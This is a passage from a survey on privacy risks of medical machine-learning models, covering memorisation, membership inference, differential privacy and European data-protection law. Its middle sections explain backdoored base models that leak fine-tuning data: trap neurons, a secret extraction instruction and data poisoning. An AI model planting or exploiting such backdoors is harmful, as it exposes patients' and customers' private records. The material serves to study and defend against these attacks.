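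The depression test could have missed a small leak. The statistical uncertainty allows for an advantage of up to about 1.6 points, and an average over 300 people could hide a few who were badly exposed. About a third of the patients with depression were first diagnosed after the 1,000th event in their history, possibly too late for the generated text to reach.

Another test separated memorization from good guessing. The researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's history and trained a second model on the result. The medical history couldn't help predict the label, so the model could do better than chance only by memorizing it. The model memorized very little. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its score for the training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549, while its score for other patients stayed at about 0.5.

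This test also covers individuals, so it better answers Knolle and colleagues' criticism of averages. At the best point in training, the model gave either label a probability above 75% for only two of the 228,508 patients, and it was wrong about one of them. When the researchers deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients, that model recovered the labels almost perfectly, including 979 with a probability above 75%. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation. It doesn't show how well a model memorises an unusual diagnosis, which may be easier to memorise than an arbitrary letter.

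### Telling memory from medical knowledge

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, had earlier applied six tests to another model trained on MIMIC-IV. They examined how much an attacker must know about a patient before the model reveals an infectious disease, substance abuse or a mental health condition. They counted a prediction as positive if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the model's continuations.

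The model made no positive predictions when given only demographic details. With the first 50 codes from each history, it made 202 positive predictions for mental health diagnoses. Of these, 72% were correct, but the model missed 89% of the patients who had such a diagnosis. An attacker who has 50 of a patient's codes already knows a great deal about that patient. The improvement also does not necessarily come from memorization, since Stibbe and colleagues saw a similar improvement with patients who were not in their model's training data.

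Two cases show how hard it is to tell whether a model has memorized a patient's record or is predicting from general patterns. One patient's history included a very low count of a certain type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. A doctor might have suspected the same. In the other case, the model was given little more than the fact that a 48-year-old with a history of falls had visited the emergency department, yet it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The model may have memorized this patient's record, or the prediction may reflect how often alcohol abuse appears with similar histories in the data.

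Tonekaboni and colleagues investigated such cases by changing the patient's age and running the model again. If a prediction disappears after a trivial change, the model probably memorized one person. In the examples they describe, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern. They also tried membership inference and found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

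### Language models that repeat patients' notes

Models trained on doctors' notes can leak more obviously, because they can write out text they have memorized. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. When given the beginnings of those records, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

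A model could hardly guess hundreds of names, though some may belong to doctors, since the example in the paper is a doctor's signature. Some of the ages could be lucky guesses. The researchers had left the identifying details in the notes to see whether the model would repeat them. Hospitals normally remove such details first, although the software for doing this misses some. A manual check of a sample of 200 outputs found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive items, such as a history of substance abuse.

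When prompted with 50 tokens from a record, the model reproduced a run of 30 tokens in 2.3% of cases, compared with 28.2% when prompted with 500. However, the original model, which had not been trained on the records, did so in 7.2% of cases with the longer prompt, because medical notes contain a lot of standard wording.

In another model, copying had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the training data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks, as is usual, will therefore still release a model that has memorised parts of its training data.

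Repeated text may add to the problem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual software for removing duplicates leaves such copies in place. Doctors often paste an earlier note into a new one and change a few lines, so a patient with a long illness may appear in the data many times in almost the same words.

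### How all these results can be true

Detecting that a patient's data was used in training is a different task from recovering her diagnosis. A membership attack needs only a small, consistent change in confidence, which can be found by comparing many models. The same change may be far too small to make a model write "depression" in a continuation. Stibbe and colleagues did not try a likelihood-ratio attack, so their results don't contradict those of Knolle and colleagues, and some of the patients they studied might be vulnerable to such an attack.

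The strength of the attack also matters, so a hospital that tries one simple attack and finds nothing has only weak evidence that its patients are safe. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested a clinical question-answering model using only the model's confidence, with no reference model. The attack scored 0.54 and caught 1.5% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, barely better than guessing. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), a similar attack on ClinicalBERT scored 0.66 for single samples of text. Adding a reference model raised that to 0.90, and combining all of a patient's notes raised it to 0.99. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2025) also found large disparities between attacks and recommends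 combining several.

The data also differ, since the Yale notes contained names that a model could repeat and MIMIC-IV does not. Removing names doesn't stop membership inference, though, because the attacker supplies the record. In *De-identification is not enough*, an attack on a model trained on de-identified notes scored 0.79.

Finally, the amount of training data greatly affects how much a model can store about each patient. Stibbe and colleagues' main model had 49.5 million weights and learned from 290 million events, so it could not store much about any one person. A model of that size trained on 1,000 patients has dozens of weights for every event. A hospital that trains a model on its few hundred patients with a rare cancer is closer to the second case, and knowing that someone was in the training data also reveals the most there. The reassuring result for 228,508 general patients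 does not show that such a model would protect patients' privacy.

### Rebuilding faces

An attacker can also try to recover faces by adjusting a picture until a face-recognition model classifies it as a particular person. Liu and colleagues used this method to make substitute training data, and most of their pictures looked nothing like the real people. But in 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart produced recognisable faces this way from a simple model trained on 40 people.

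Later attackers improved the pictures by using a program that generates realistic faces, trained on public photographs. A realistic face is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because the generator may have supplied most of the details. An auditor has to check whether the face resembles the targeted person more than chance would explain.

Image generators can expose their training data more directly. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) found that generators trained on medical scans can memorise them. Larger datasets and smaller models reduced memorisation, and training for too long increased it, which matches the results for health records.

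### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that adding or removing one person's record can't make any outcome much more likely. The privacy budget, ε, limits the increase, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure, which Knolle and colleagues set at one divided by the number of records.

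A developer can achieve this by changing how the model is trained. At each step, the training program works out how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total. The limit prevents an unusual patient's record from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the effect it still has.

The formula directly limits membership inference. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can catch at most 0.27% of members, compared with more than 12% for Askari and Golnari's leakiest classifier. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion that somebody was in the data cannot raise it above about 2.7%. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the formula allows an almost perfect attack. Real attacks usually do much worse than the formula allows, so a large ε may still help in practice, but it guarantees little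 protection.

*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) points out that the guarantee usually covers one image, while a patient may have contributed many. The patient's total privacy budget (ε) grows with the number of images. Knolle and colleagues used about 18 mammograms per woman, so an ε of 1 for each image amounts to an ε of about 18 for an average woman. In their experiments, stronger privacy reduced the risk to patients, but with an ε of 1 some patients' scores still exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend applying the guarantee to all of a patient's images together.

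### The cost in accuracy

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured how much differential privacy reduces diagnostic performance on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They took models already trained on different collections of images and trained them further with differential privacy. The table gives the average AUC for diagnosis, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

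| What the model learned from first | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Boston chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Web images without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Nothing | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |

The noise does the most harm to models with little relevant training beforehand. At the strictest setting, a model already trained on chest X-rays lost five points, while one trained only on everyday photographs lost almost 18. Most of the loss came from using differential privacy at all, and relaxing the privacy budget from 1 to 9 recovered only about one point for the best model. A hospital that has accepted this loss might as well choose the stricter setting, at least for models like these.

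The model with the best result was first trained on Boston patients' X-rays without privacy protection, so the guarantee covers only the patients in the later training. PhysioNet's advice to treat models derived from MIMIC as sensitive would still apply. Protecting both groups lowered the AUC to 0.772 at the strictest setting, which was still better than with initial training on web images.

Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic and cite research in which strong privacy reduced accuracy very little. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite a review of 74 medical studies, which found that models generally remained useful with an ε near 10 but often lost accuracy near 1, especially with small and varied groups of patients, who most need the protection. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says that hospitals have not widely adopted differential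 privacy.

### Does it also stop poisoning?

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record, so it should also limit the influence of a poisoned one. *Amulet* (2025), which describes software for testing how defences affect other risks, reports that differential privacy suppressed a backdoor in a language model with 3 billion parameters when the attacker had poisoned only a few records. The defence also lowered accuracy from about 96%, by up to 2 points with an ε of 8 and by up to 7.6 points with an ε of 1.

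The protection weakens as the attacker adds more records, because the privacy budget for a group is roughly ε multiplied by its size. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. With an ε of 1 for each document, the group's budget would be 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The noise might still disrupt the backdoor, but a developer would have to test that.

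Other experiments have given conflicting results. *Amulet* describes one study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, and another that attributed the benefit entirely to the limit on each record's influence. The settings that helped against poisoning in the second study were too loose to guarantee any privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives a mathematical guarantee against backdoors from differential privacy, but its experiments used small, standard image datasets, and it is unclear how well the guarantee would protect a hospital.

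When institutions train a model together, the noise can also help the attacker. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) considers dishonest partners who either add the required noise to their updates or secretly leave it out. Adding the noise made the backdoor much less effective, but it may also make a poisoned update harder for the other partners to recognise.

Differential privacy limits what Eve can learn about the people in Bob's photographs, but it doesn't stop her from tampering with his model after he has trained it. As long as she has only the weights, nothing she does to them can reveal more about any one record than the guarantee allows.

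## Base models altered to reveal the data they are later tuned on

Hospitals and banks generally download a language model rather than train one from scratch. They fine-tune it on their own records, usually on their own computers, so the model's maker never sees the records. But the maker can alter the model beforehand so that the fine-tuned version reveals the records it learned from. This kind of backdoor breaks confidentiality, whereas most of those described so far break a model's integrity by changing its answers.

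It also reverses the order of events in Alice's case. Eve altered a model that Bob had already trained, and she never saw his photographs. Here the attacker alters the model before the victim trains it on private data. Keeping the data secret doesn't help, because the victim trains the altered model on it. To extract the data, the attacker needs either the fine-tuned weights or a way to query the fine-tuned model. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives a plausible example of query access, in which a hospital tunes a model on health records and lets other hospitals that lack the expertise to do the same query it.

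### Weights that store a training record

Two papers from 2024, both called *Privacy Backdoors*, describe different ways to do this. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, turn neurons into "data traps" that each store one training example. A neuron in the trap computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the record, written as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the record makes h positive, a standard training step subtracts ηgx from w and ηg from b, where η is the step size and g is how quickly the model's error grows as h grows. The change in w is therefore the record multiplied by the change in b. The attacker chose the starting values of w and b, so he can work out both changes and divide the change in w by the change in b to recover the record.

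For example, suppose a record consists of the numbers 0.4 and 0.7, and ηg is 10. Training lowers the two weights by 4 and 7 and the constant by 10. Dividing 4 and 7 by 10 recovers the record exactly.

Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and later records would normally mix with the first. Feng and Tramèr prevent this by making each trap neuron work only once. The first record that activates the neuron changes its weights so much that it outputs zero for every later record, so its weights stop changing.

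The trap closes only if the model gives the wrong answer for the captured record. Setting off the trap makes the answer almost random, so with C possible answers the chance of a wrong one is 1 − 1/C. That is 99.9% for a model with 1,000 answers but only 50% for a loan model that answers "approve" or "refuse". A trap that fails to close keeps firing and can ruin the model, so the researchers mostly used fewer traps than there were possible answers. That limit would leave the loan model with room for only one trap.

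Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from an image model and a language model. The pictures were grey and slightly patchy but recognisable, and the best recovered questions were nearly perfect. The traps reduced the models' accuracy, and the researchers reported results only from runs in which the tuned model still worked. They needed the tuned weights to read the traps in these models. They also recovered a picture from a much smaller model using only queries. This took fewer than 10,000 queries, but with inputs that an ordinary service might not accept. A hospital that publishes its tuned weights is therefore in much more danger from this attack than one that only lets people query the model.

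The traps also weaken the usual argument for a loose differential-privacy budget, which is that real attacks learn less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr built a trap for one chosen record that leaked almost as much as the guarantee allowed. A developer who doesn't trust the source of the base model therefore needs a budget small enough to protect people even in the worst case.

### Making training records easier to detect

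Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in the other *Privacy Backdoors*, alter a model to make membership inference more accurate. The attacker starts with a list of records he suspects the victim will use. For an image model, he trains it to do unusually badly on those records while preserving its performance on everything else. If the victim then tunes the model on one of the listed records, its error on that record falls sharply, while its error on the others stays high.

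This did not work well on language models, so for those the attacker does the opposite and makes the model memorise the listed records. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's memory of the listed records that are in the victim's data, and the model gradually forgets the others. Both methods make the records the victim used easier to distinguish from those the victim didn't use.

One test used ClinicalBERT, tuned on hospital notes from MIMIC-IV. The researchers invented 150 short records, each linking a fake patient to a rare disease, and put 75 of them on the attacker's list. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack detected 93.3% of the listed records that were in the tuning data, compared with 2.4% for an unaltered ClinicalBERT. If 1% of the people an attacker checked were in the data, about 49% of those he flagged would be in it, compared with about 2% for the unaltered model.

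The altered model also predicted hospital text better than the original, both before and after tuning, so its performance would not deter a hospital from using it. But the invented records were single sentences about diseases that ClinicalBERT had not seen in its earlier training, and the attacker knew their exact wording. A real patient's notes are longer, and an attacker would have to obtain them first.

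The attacker does not need a complete list of targets. In another test, on personal details such as names and addresses, the attack detected 87% of the listed records and 66% of similar records that were not on the list, compared with 5% for an unaltered model. It was weaker when the victim trained only a small adapter, detecting about 33% of the listed records. *PreCurious* points out that an attacker can publish recommended settings with the model, and that many users will follow them.

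Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, which would expose an intermediary's altered copy but not a dishonest developer.

### A model that repeats its customers' queries

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers whole queries from a chatbot's tuning data using only the ability to query the finished chatbot. A customer's tuning data pairs queries with good answers, and the queries may be the more sensitive half. If a hospital wants a model to summarise notes, for example, each query contains a patient's note.

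Before releasing the model, the provider trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data. The instruction includes a word, and the model has to produce a query that begins with that word or say that there is none. At this stage, the provider has only its own queries to train on.

After a customer fine-tunes the backdoored model, it repeats the customer's queries instead of the provider's. A chat model learns to predict users' queries as well as the answers, though it normally produces only answers. The backdoor makes it produce the kind of query it has learned to predict, and fine-tuning shifts those predictions toward the customer's queries.

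Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how far a model's choice of next word after "Please" differed from what it had learned to predict in users' queries. On a scale where zero means no difference, the figure was 0.61 for a model without the backdoor and 0.11 for one with it.

They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, tuning each on 5,000 samples from a general collection and separately on 5,000 from a finance collection. Less than 0.3% of the queries in either set also appeared in the provider's data. To measure partial success, they compared each output with the real query that shared the longest opening with it:

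match = 2p / (q + r)

Here p is the length of the shared opening, q is the length of the real query and r is the length of the output, all in tokens. If the query and the output each have 20 tokens and the first ten agree, the match is 50%. This table gives the finance results when the attacker knew a real opening word. The untouched models had the same tuning and received the same instruction, but had no backdoor.

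| Model | Average match, untouched → backdoored | Best of ten outputs, untouched → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 8.9% → 20.3% | 19.4% → 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 18.6% → 40.9% | 31.6% → 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.5% → 37.6% | 28.5% → 67.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 23.7% → 47.6% | 38.2% → 76.5% |

The untouched models' scores show how much of the match comes from ordinary memorisation and from luck, since many questions begin similarly. The backdoor roughly doubled the average score in every model. It did not reduce the models' general abilities, so a customer who ran the usual tests would not find it.

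The headline figures count only queries that the attack recovered word for word. In the best result, it recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries when the attacker had to guess the opening words, and 94.9% when the attacker knew them all and how many queries began with each. Guessing might be harder in practice, because the list of common opening words came partly from the same general collection the researchers used as a test. But a version of the attack that needed no opening words recovered 41.3% of the general queries from one of the smaller models.

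That version used 15,000 outputs. The 94.9% result took 200 outputs for every query in the data, or a million in total, and a bank might notice one customer asking for that many. The attacker also has to work out which outputs are real queries from the tuning data. The researchers could check against that data, but an attacker would have to rely on clues such as repetition, since a model is more likely to repeat a query it has memorised.

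### Training on the queries as well as the answers

The attack depends on a setting in the customer's fine-tuning software that determines which parts of a conversation count towards the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, so if the whole conversation counts, the model learns to predict the customer's queries and memorises many of them. If only the answers count, the model still receives the queries as input, but training does much less to make it memorise them.

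When Zhang and colleagues excluded the queries from the loss, the average match for one model fell from 29.8% to 5.2% on the general data. An unaltered model that had trained on the queries scored 13.4%. They now conclude that extraction is infeasible without the loss on queries, a question the 2025 version of their paper left to future research.

They present this result as an explanation of the attack, not as a defence, but it is the easiest protection in the paper to adopt. A hospital that wants better answers can usually change the setting without losing much. The change doesn't protect private details in the answers, such as a diagnosis in a summary. Zhang and colleagues did not try to recover answers and say that future work should. The change also wouldn't reliably stop the traps that Feng and Tramèr built, which store a record while the model is learning to classify it.

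Customers may not know which setting they are using. The version of Hugging Face's TRL, a popular fine-tuning program, that Zhang and colleagues used counted the loss on both prompts and answers by default. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a later version counts only the answer when prompts and completions are separate, but users with data in chat format must switch this on themselves. Two hospitals could therefore train on the same notes with the same program and get different protection because they arranged their files differently. According to a reply in *MedGemma finetuning*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a tuning example for Google's medical model MedGemma trained on both prompts and answers.

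### The defences Zhang and colleagues tested

A customer could look for the backdoor by asking the tuned model, in various ways, to repeat its training queries. When the attacker had used an instruction in plain English, a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the queries from the backdoored model and 4.6% from an untouched one, a difference that a customer could notice. When the attacker had used an instruction that no customer would think of trying, the same request recovered only 6.2%, while the attacker's own instruction still recovered 35.9%.

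Further training on clean data made the leak worse, although it can weaken some other backdoors, because the model memorised the customer's queries better with each pass through the data. The average match rose from 10.5% after one pass to 62.9% after ten. After one or two passes, the backdoored model did no better than an untouched model did after five, so a customer might reduce the risk by stopping early. Zhang and colleagues do not say how useful the chatbot would be at that point.

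Differential privacy stopped the attack almost completely. In a test with mathematics problems, it cut the average match from 50.9% to 1.3%, even with a very loose privacy budget of 100. But the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to 4.6%, and training needed about one and a half times as much time and memory. The researchers reasonably consider these drawbacks too great, though a customer teaching a chatbot to answer simple questions might lose less accuracy.

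Many older defences don't apply to this attack. Some need a clean copy of the model, which the customer doesn't have. Others look for triggers in ordinary inputs, but this attack uses a separate instruction. Training only an adapter, compressing the tuned model and adding safety training made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues did not test Microsoft's scanner. The provider planted the backdoor with more than 4,000 examples of the secret instruction, so the model may well have memorised the instruction, and the scanner might extract it. But the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and this trigger produces a different query each time. A person reading the extracted text might still spot the instruction if the scanner did not flag it.

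### Account numbers and joint training

A bank's queries may contain account numbers, which are harder for a model to memorise than sentences because they are random and may appear only once. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted invented secrets of this kind into three datasets, including one of medical questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of them. The comparison may be unfair because the test also required a check code that was part of the newer attack's design. Still, it suggests that a customer's question is easier to recover than the number in it.

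Their own attack recovered over 98% of the secrets. It relies on malicious code that comes with the model and runs during tuning, so checking the weights alone would not reveal it. They found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model. A bank can avoid this attack by choosing a model that runs on standard software the bank already trusts.

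Institutions that tune a model jointly face a similar danger from their coordinator. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of storing records in neurons to this setting. The coordinator sends every institution an altered adapter that stores each training sample in a separate neuron. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the samples in tests on four collections, one of which contained questions about medical records. It is designed to work even if encryption lets the coordinator see only the total of the institutions' updates. But it needs public data resembling the private records, and such data may be hard to find for a rare disease.

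### What the attacker needs

The finance data in the main experiment were public questions and answers mixed with general instructions, so these results don't show that the attack recovers a bank's private conversations, though the models would learn those in the same way. Li and colleagues cite a South Korean inspection that found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers, so a bank can't assume that its data is free of such numbers.

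The attack by Zhang and colleagues also requires a malicious provider, or an intermediary like Eve who alters an honest provider's model and republishes it. A malicious provider would risk its reputation if anyone found the backdoor. This risk probably deters large companies more than it deters someone offering a specialised medical model from an anonymous account.

Finally, the attacker must be able to query the tuned model. A hospital that lets only its own staff use the model shuts out most attackers, but anyone can query a chatbot on a bank's website. The bank can limit how many replies each user gets and filter out any reply that closely matches a query in its tuning data. Zhang and colleagues leave such filters to future research. The bank has the tuning data it needs to build one, but the filter would probably miss a query that the model had slightly reworded.

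## The European opinion on when a model is personal data, and the security rules beside it

Before a European hospital shares a model, it must know whether privacy law treats the weights as information about its patients. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU countries. Ireland's regulator had asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

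The European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model designed to give out personal data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Regulators have to assess all other models case by case. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but national regulators are supposed to take "utmost account" of it when they investigate a model.

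### The test for anonymity

The GDPR covers information about people whom somebody can identify, however a computer encodes it. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both insignificantly likely:

- Somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training set from the model itself.
- Somebody obtains such data from the model's answers, whether or not they were trying to.

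The regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so two regulators could disagree about the same test results. Its requirement that the likelihood be insignificant for any person in the data is demanding, because Knolle and colleagues found that models that looked safe on average exposed some patients almost perfectly.

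### What regulators weigh

Regulators start with the training data, the model and how the developer trained it. Unusual records in the data make people easier to identify. Regulators also consider what other information an attacker might have, how much time and money it would take to get more, and what current technology can do. An attack that is impractical today may become practical, so a model that passes the test now could fail it later.

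How a developer releases a model affects whether it counts as personal data. Anyone can download open weights, and nobody knows how many people will attack them or by what methods. If only a hospital's employees can use a model, the regulator has fewer people and methods to consider and may accept less testing. But the regulator should still consider what someone with direct access to the model could do, including after an unintended disclosure. A filter that removes names from a model's answers helps protect against queries, but not against someone who has the weights.

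The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB suggests that regulators ask how the developer chose its data, what it removed, whether it used differential privacy and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference. They can also compare the amount of training data with the number of weights. If the regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has broken its duty to show compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

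The EDPB warns that passing a test only shows resistance to the attacks tested. If a hospital tuned a base model that somebody had altered to leak, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, it could run every standard attack and find little, because only the attacker knows the secret instruction that triggers the leak.

France's regulator, CNIL, has gone further by giving developers a method for deciding whether the GDPR applies to their model, set out in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It is also working with three partners on a shared library of privacy tests. The library, described in CNIL's *PANAME*, could make results from different developers easier to compare.

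### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) argued that language models store no personal data. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) explains that software first cuts text into tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The same tokens occur in other words, such as "Mühe", the German word for effort, which combines "Mü" and "he". Training adjusts the model's weights to capture how likely tokens are to follow each other in different contexts, and the commissioner concludes that the model contains no entry for Mia Müller.

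The commissioner compares word fragments with what the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, vehicle numbers and exam answers. Unlike word fragments, each of these points to a particular person or their belongings.

This argument is weak, because an ordinary text file also stores a name as letters that occur in thousands of other words. The deciding factor is whether somebody can recover the name along with facts about the person. The language model that Li and colleagues tuned on Yale's hospital records reproduced 901 names.

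The Hamburg commissioner's argument about effort is better. The Court of Justice counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate time, money and labour. The commissioner says that extraction attacks need expertise and a copy of the training data to check the results against, and that some may be illegal in Germany. One well-known attack cost $200 in queries, not counting the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

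The effort an attack takes depends on the model, though. A membership attack on a hospital's classifier may need only one query about a patient, and anyone who planted a privacy backdoor in the base model has already done the difficult work. The argument about effort is also very close to the EDPB's own test, so the real disagreement is over whether one answer fits every language model. Even if Hamburg were right, its reasoning about tokens would not apply to Bob's model, which recognises faces.

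From this view, the commissioner concludes that keeping a language model on a server needs no justification under privacy law, and that people can demand access, correction or deletion only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The commissioner also concludes that a company using a model is not responsible if the developer trained it unlawfully, but still advises anyone running a model to guard against extraction.

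*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It compares the prompt to a key, and says that whether the model contains personal data depends on how likely someone is to use that key in a given application.

### Court rulings and amendments since 2024

The rulings closest to this dispute are about copyright. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that a Munich court treated song lyrics memorised in a language model as copies. Much like Hamburg, OpenAI had argued that its models learn general patterns and don't store particular texts. The court reasoned that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model because users could reproduce them from it. The ruling was not final when The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reported it.

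England's High Court reached the opposite result in a case about an image generator. According to the law firm De Bandt, it held that the model neither stored nor reproduced Getty Images' photographs. The two courts applied different laws to different models, so both could be right. Neither court decided what counts as personal data, but the Munich reasoning makes it harder to argue that a model can't contain something because it stores only numbers.

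A privacy ruling of September 2025, EDPS v SRB, may matter more. An EU agency had given a consultancy comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, with codes in place of their names. The Court of Justice accepted that such data can be personal for the agency, which can match the codes to names, without being personal for a recipient who can't. The EDPB followed this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it.

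The ruling could help a hospital that gives its model's weights to one laboratory under a contract, if the laboratory has no access to patients' records. It helps much less with open weights, because an insurer or employer with records to compare may download them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. National governments rejected the change in the position they agreed in October 2026, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, including some sensitive data. The existing definition applies for now. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament settles its own position, which should happen in February, according to Rudl (2026),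 in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

### One hospital model, step by step

Suppose a French hospital has trained a neural network on the records of 40,000 emergency patients to predict who will need intensive care. It replaced the patients' names with codes and now wants to publish the weights online.

The first step is to ask whether the training data was personal. It was, because the hospital can match the codes to its patients. If the hospital had trained the model only on anonymous statistics, the GDPR would not apply to the weights.

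Next, the hospital checks whether the model file contains any records. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records, so the assessment could stop there. A neural network normally doesn't, so the hospital has to find out what somebody could infer from the model.

The third step is to consider who might attack the model and what they already know. Suppose this is the only emergency department in its town, and 30% of the town's adults are in the data. Take a patient with a vulnerability score of 0.99, whom an attack would catch 58% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The chance that the attacker is right after flagging a local resident with that score is

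(0.30 × 0.58) / (0.30 × 0.58 + 0.70 × 0.001) = 99.6%

That compares with about 85% when only 1% of the people tested are in the data, so naming the hospital on the download page would make the attack more reliable. The attacker still needs some of the patient's record, though a few basic details are enough for some emergency patients.

Suppose the hospital then tests the model and the average score is 0.52, close to guessing, but 12 patients score above 0.95. An attacker would learn only that those patients had been to the emergency department. That is less serious than learning a diagnosis, but it is still health information, and the likelihood of an attacker learning it has to be insignificant for each patient. With these results, a regulator would probably not accept that the public weights are anonymous.

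The hospital might still be able to release the model, but it would need a legal basis for sharing personal data and would have to meet the stricter conditions for health data. A German court let Meta train AI on sensitive facts that users had made public themselves, according to Freshfields (2025), but patients have not made their hospital records public. The hospital would also have to respond to patients who asked it to erase their data, and erasure is hardly possible once strangers have copies of the weights.

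Other facts could change the result:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Only hospital staff can use the model | Fewer likely attackers, so the same scores might be acceptable |
| Other hospitals can query it but not download it | Query limits count in its favour, though the regulator would still consider a leak of the weights |
| The hospital used differential privacy with a small ε for each patient | Much stronger evidence, perhaps enough for public release |
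| Every patient in the data had the same cancer | Membership reveals a diagnosis, so the case for anonymity is weaker |
| The hospital tuned a base model from an unknown publisher | Good test results are less convincing, because the publisher may know a way to make the model leak |

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties the risk to what someone must already know and what the model then reveals. In one of its examples, which involves no attacker, a doctor is writing a discharge note for one patient and the software completes a sentence with another patient's name and a phone number. The EDPB's test also covers this case, because it includes data that people obtain by accident.

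### Orders to delete a model

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says European regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the records it shouldn't have used. If erasing those records isn't possible, regulators can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as the order is proportionate. They may accept retraining instead.

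If a model contains personal data, the EDPB expects a buyer to check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the law. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not prevent people from using the model, though a regulator can still act on the original training.

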